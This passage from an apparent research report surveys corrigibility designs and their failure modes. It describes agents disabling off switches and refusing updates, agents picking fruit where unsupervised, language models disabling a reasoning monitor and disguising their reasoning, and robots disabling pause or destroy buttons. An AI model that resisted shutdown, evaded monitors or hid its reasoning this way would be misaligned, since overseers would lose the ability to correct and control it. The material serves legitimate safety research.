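The agent's total score is its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes gaining power as much as losing it.

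A small grid with an off switch, invented for this report, shows the effect. The robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target square, but its owner will switch it off on the way with probability 0.4 unless it first disables the switch. The auxiliary goals are to reach each of the other squares, and the robot's score on each is its chance of getting there. Disabling the switch raises all these chances from 0.6 to 1, so the penalty is 0.4. With a penalty weight of 20, the robot scores 10 − 8 = 2 for disabling the switch and 6 for leaving it alone.

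The robot would receive the same penalty for distracting its owner, since that would raise the same chances by the same amount. The designer therefore doesn't have to list every method of removal or capture, as they would with a rule against disabling correction.

The weight is hard to set. In this grid, a weight of 20 stops the robot from disabling the switch only if the target is worth less than 20. If the target were worth 50, disabling the switch would raise the expected reward by 20 and add a penalty of only 8. A much larger weight would also discourage harmless actions, such as opening a door, that change where the robot could go. The penalty also depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. If only one in ten of them required the robot to stay on, the penalty for disabling the switch would shrink to 0.04, and the robot would disable it.

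#### Ranked objectives

Nayebi doesn't rely on this penalty alone. It is fourth in a list of five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the person's approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid changing what is attainable for the auxiliary goals.
5. Do the task.

The weights have to be far enough apart that success on lower objectives can't make up for failing to wait for approval. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10 and has a weight of 1, while truthfulness and low impact have weights of 45 and 41. By acting without approval, the agent could gain at most 90 + 41 + 20 = 151 points on these three objectives. Nayebi's conditions require a weight above 75.5 for waiting. Acting without approval changes that objective's score from 1 to −1, so the agent loses more than 151 points.

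Nayebi proved that in a single round of the off-switch game, the agent's best policy is always to wait, keep the switch working and tell the truth, whatever each side knows. In the file example, always waiting would reduce the expected payoff from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant couldn't communicate. But Nayebi's version lets the assistant send messages, and an honest report of which code it had written would raise the payoff to 2.

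The guarantee is much weaker for agents that act repeatedly and have only learned approximations of the five objectives. Nayebi derives an upper limit on the probability that such an agent breaks one of the rules. The theorem's conditions can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent gives very little weight to anything beyond its next step. Even with γ at 0.1, the formula for the limit multiplies the agent's errors by 111 over three rounds and by about 1.1 billion over ten. (The 1/9 threshold and both multipliers are original calculations from the theorem.) The theorem therefore gives little assurance about agents that plan far ahead.

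Nayebi also proved that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, for example if it waits for the approval of a careless supervisor. No general test can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has altered, will ever break the rules, so inspectors can check only a limited number of steps.

### Preferences that do not compare stopping with continuing

Thornley's theorem applies to agents that have a preference about being shut down. His proposed solution is to give agents incomplete preferences, so that they compare runs only with other runs of the same length.

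Unlike exact indifference, this lack of preference survives small improvements to either run, because the agent never compares runs of different lengths.

Suppose an agent that discovers facts can leave its shutdown button alone or spend some of its time blocking it. (The figures are an original illustration.)

| Option | Facts in a short run | Facts in a long run | Chance of a short run |
|---|---|---|---|
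| Leave the button alone | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| Block the button | 1 | 4 | 1% |

An agent that maximizes the average number of facts blocks the button, because doing so raises the average from 3.5 to about 4.0. An agent that compares only runs of the same length leaves the button alone, because blocking it means one fewer fact whether the run is short or long. Blocking makes a long run more likely, but this agent ignores that.

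According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, an agent that ignores these probabilities treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed, which can reduce its performance and leaves it short of full corrigibility. For example, suppose a supervisor has ordered a shutdown, and such orders fail one time in a million. The agent could use its last minutes to discover one more fact, or to prepare to discover three more if it kept running. If it gives equal weight to shutting down on time and to running on, it gives up an almost certain fact to prepare for outlasting the shutdown order.

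Incomplete preferences also provide no protection if the agent would discover the same number of facts in each case whether or not it blocks the button, because it then has no reason to block it and no reason not to.

### Goals that ignore the gain from blocking updates

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* leaves the agent's original goal in place and changes how actions toward it earn reward. The agent can refuse updates, but its immediate reward for each action is the same as if it had refused them, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

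The design depends on letting the agent refuse updates without penalty. Blocking updates helps the agent achieve its original goal, so without that option, actions that block them would still have high predicted values. With it, any way of blocking updates that takes effort or resources is worse than refusing them. The agent also receives its reward before carrying out the action, so it can't increase the reward by tampering with the scoring.

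Hudson proved that the method produces a corrigible goal from any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. Until somebody requests an update, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. An extended version also discourages the agent from building incorrigible successors, but designers must identify the actions that would create them.

#### Three experiments

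Hudson first tested the method on a grid where an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its goal. Each tile had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown, and the agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. One tile represented an unauthorized shutdown channel, and the other represented the official channel, which the agent could also ignore in most versions of the experiment. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the unauthorized tile and obey the official one. The table shows how agents treated the official channel when both tiles were active, over 64 training runs for each method.

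| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for accepting shutdown | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No ability to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

With a 90% chance of a shutdown signal, 89% is close to the highest rate possible. Enforced obedience is not enough, since most of the agents that couldn't refuse learned to disable the tile before it could send a signal.

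In the second experiment, agents earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe fruit from then on. Standard agents refused about 95% of these updates. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to pick unripe fruit mostly where nobody was watching. In the grids with the most fruit, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised unripe fruits and 5.2 unsupervised ones. This was a form of capture, because the supervisor could still correct them but rarely saw a reason to. Transformed agents accepted 95% to 98% of updates and did not avoid supervision.

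A large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but agents given this reward often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one and get themselves updated. In the correction environment, rewarding correction too much creates the same incentive to provoke it.

The third experiment used the language models Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Hudson gave them coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating on the tests, and told them to cheat. A monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when a prompt described the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to almost zero, although nearly all came from Kimi-K2.5.

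This is weaker evidence than the grids. The prompt for the transformed goal told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The drop from 73% to 1% may therefore show only that the models followed a direct instruction. Hudson expects training on the transformed goal to be more robust than a prompt, but the experiment didn't test that.

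#### Reasons the transformation leaves in place

The transformation removes only one reason for disempowering a supervisor, the gain from avoiding updates. A transformed robot otherwise acts as it would have if it could refuse updates without losing anything. If its original goal gave it a reason to take all its owner's electricity, that reason remains, and taking the electricity might, as a side effect, leave the owner unable to send an update. Hudson acknowledges both this risk and the risk that an agent could do serious damage before anyone requests an update. Combining the method with penalties such as attainable utility preservation might help.

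The method also doesn't discourage blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the AI, so Hudson advises developers to make sure that disrupting the update channel always has at least a small downside.

### The supervisor's power as the goal

The designs so far all add restraint to an agent that has another task. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility the agent's overriding objective. The agent would aim to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control it. It would have reason to protect itself only to serve that aim. Max Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the agent should have no other goals, not even moral values or a goal of being harmless. With no competing goal, the agent would have nothing to gain by weakening its principals' control.

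In *0. CAST*, an essay introducing the proposal, Harms sees some chance that even ordinary training methods could produce an agent that becomes more corrigible over time, if its builders understand corrigibility and aim for it. Harms later became less optimistic. Developers who fix the visible signs of a flaw may become unable to detect the flaw while it is still there, and they can't safely deploy the system to check whether it remains.

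Defining the goal has also proved difficult. Harms wrote a formula that measured a person's power by how much better the results would be, judged by a given set of values, if the person's actions expressed those values than if the person held different values and acted on those. An agent could increase this difference by making the results in the second case as bad as possible. Since people usually act on the values they hold, the agent would have had reason to make the world terrible in exactly the situations that normally occur. Harms withdrew the formula after discovering this.

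#### Maximizing human power in general

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a broader goal. The robot tries to increase people's ability to attain whatever goals they might have, without trying to guess their actual goals. It uses the measure of human power described earlier, on which someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. The robot usually chooses the action with the highest score. This "soft" maximization is meant to limit the damage if the measure is slightly wrong.

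The robot combines different people's power into a score in a way that protects those who have little. In a simple version, a person with w bits of power contributes −2^(−w) to the score. If two people have one bit each, the total is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If one of them drops to zero bits, that person contributes −1, and the other's contribution is always negative, so the total is less than −1 however powerful the other person becomes. The robot therefore can't justify taking away someone's last choice between two options by giving more power to somebody who already has at least one bit.

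Heitzig and Potham tested the approach on a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot knew only that the person might want to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the goal can produce helpful behavior, but the robot had no off switch, so the test couldn't show whether it would disable one.

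#### Would people ever get to use their power?

Using power often reduces it. Someone with $100 can choose among many purchases, but once they spend it, they have only what they bought. An agent that maximizes people's options might therefore stop them from ever choosing.

The measure counts a goal as attainable only if the person would actually achieve it, given how the robot behaves. Being able to make requests therefore adds nothing to the person's power if the robot refuses them all. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will eventually obey, but may first ask for confirmation. Asking reduces the risk of a mistake, and before an irreversible action it also keeps the person's options open for longer. In one simple model, where people make mistakes 10% of the time, the robot asks twice before obeying.

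The worry about delay is therefore justified, but the robot does not refuse permanently. The more patient the robot and the person are, the more often the robot asks, so an extremely patient robot might keep people waiting for a long time.

#### A robot that refuses to be paused

The conflict with corrigibility is more serious when the robot can disable its own buttons. Heitzig and Potham find that it will generally keep a pause button working but disable a destroy button, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It will enable the destroy button only if it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. If the robot thinks it empowers people a great deal, it might disable the pause button too.

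A simplified calculation, original to this report, shows why. It leaves out inequality and later rewards. Suppose a person can attain 16 goals with the robot's help, which is 4 bits of power, but only 4 goals without it, which is 2 bits. A working pause button adds one more option and raises the person's power to about 4.09 bits, but pressing it lowers their power to 2 bits. The robot keeps the button working only if the chance of a press is below about 4%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more useful. If its help makes 1,000 goals attainable, the chance has to be below about 1 in 5,500.

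Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether such behavior is undesirable, because it happens only when it increases total human power. They say the same about the robot possibly misleading people about each other's likely behavior. But a robot that disables its pause button has disempowered its supervisor, even if everyone can attain more goals as a result. The robot might also be wrong about how much it helps, and its supervisor could no longer pause it. Potham and Harms's narrower goal suits this problem better because it specifically concerns people's power to correct the agent.

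One of Heitzig and Potham's suggestions is to make the robot assume that it has a small chance of starting to act at random, or even of trying to minimize human power. They intend this to make people less dependent on the robot, but it would also give the robot a reason to keep the pause button working, which might reduce the risk.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that designs of this kind reduce performance too much. If he is right, a developer who adopts one could lose customers to competitors who don't. Some of the designs clearly do reduce performance. A large penalty for changing what is attainable discourages useful actions, an agent that always waits for approval is slow, and Thornley's agent may waste effort on events that almost never happen.

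The corrigibility transformation is the best reply to this objection. Hudson's theorem establishes that it doesn't reduce the agent's performance until someone requests an update, and it might even free resources the agent would otherwise use to avoid updates. In the grid experiment, transformed agents reached their goal in every run where the official shutdown tile was inactive. The language models also cheated on the tests just as successfully with the transformed goal (about 92%) as without it (87% to 92%).

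The theorem assumes that the agent accurately predicts what would happen if it refused updates. A well-trained agent will rarely refuse them, so developers may have to provide extra training data to keep those predictions accurate. The theorem doesn't account for this added training burden.

What counts as lost performance also depends on whose goal one uses to measure it. If a developer corrects an agent that was pursuing the wrong goal, the agent will do worse by its old goal but better by the developer's. Developers who expect to make mistakes therefore have a commercial reason to want corrigible agents, as long as they bear the consequences themselves.

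### Malicious or captured supervisors

A corrigible agent is only as trustworthy as the people who control it. Hudson warns that someone could use corrigibility to change an AI system's goal from one that benefits society to one that serves a few private interests. Someone who has captured the supervisor could do the same. Harms's proposal is especially vulnerable to this because the agent would have no moral values that might lead it to refuse. In *0. CAST*, Harms says a good outcome depends on the agent being in the hands of responsible governance.

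The Astral Codex Ten post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to a related complaint from critics that safety researchers treat any result as bad news, calling an AI system dangerous if it resists changes to its values and "easily turned evil" if it accepts them. The post points out that researchers had been calling for corrigibility for almost a decade, so they had not invented the concern after seeing the results.

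Whether it is safer for an agent to accept correction depends on how likely its goal is to be wrong and how likely its supervisors are to be malicious or captured. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent's goal has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, and that honest supervisors would catch and correct 80% of such errors. An agent that resists correction then has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If there is also a 5% chance that the supervisors are malicious or captured, a corrigible agent has about a 9% chance. If the two kinds of disaster are equally bad, corrigibility is safer until the chance of bad supervisors reaches about 17%. The case for corrigibility is therefore strongest while developers are still poor at giving agents the right goals.

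An agent that resisted only bad supervisors would be better still, but it would need to judge reliably which supervisors were bad. An agent with the wrong goal might regard anyone who tried to correct it as malicious or mistaken.

Hudson suggests controlling who can send updates and which updates they can make, through voluntary commitments, regulation or oversight bodies. One could also separate the power to switch an agent off and the power to give it a new goal. A malicious person who can only switch the agent off can deprive others of its help but can't direct it against them. Many people could therefore hold the off switch, while a change of goal would require several independent people to agree. Correcting a wrong goal would then take longer, but anyone with the off switch could stop the agent in the meantime.
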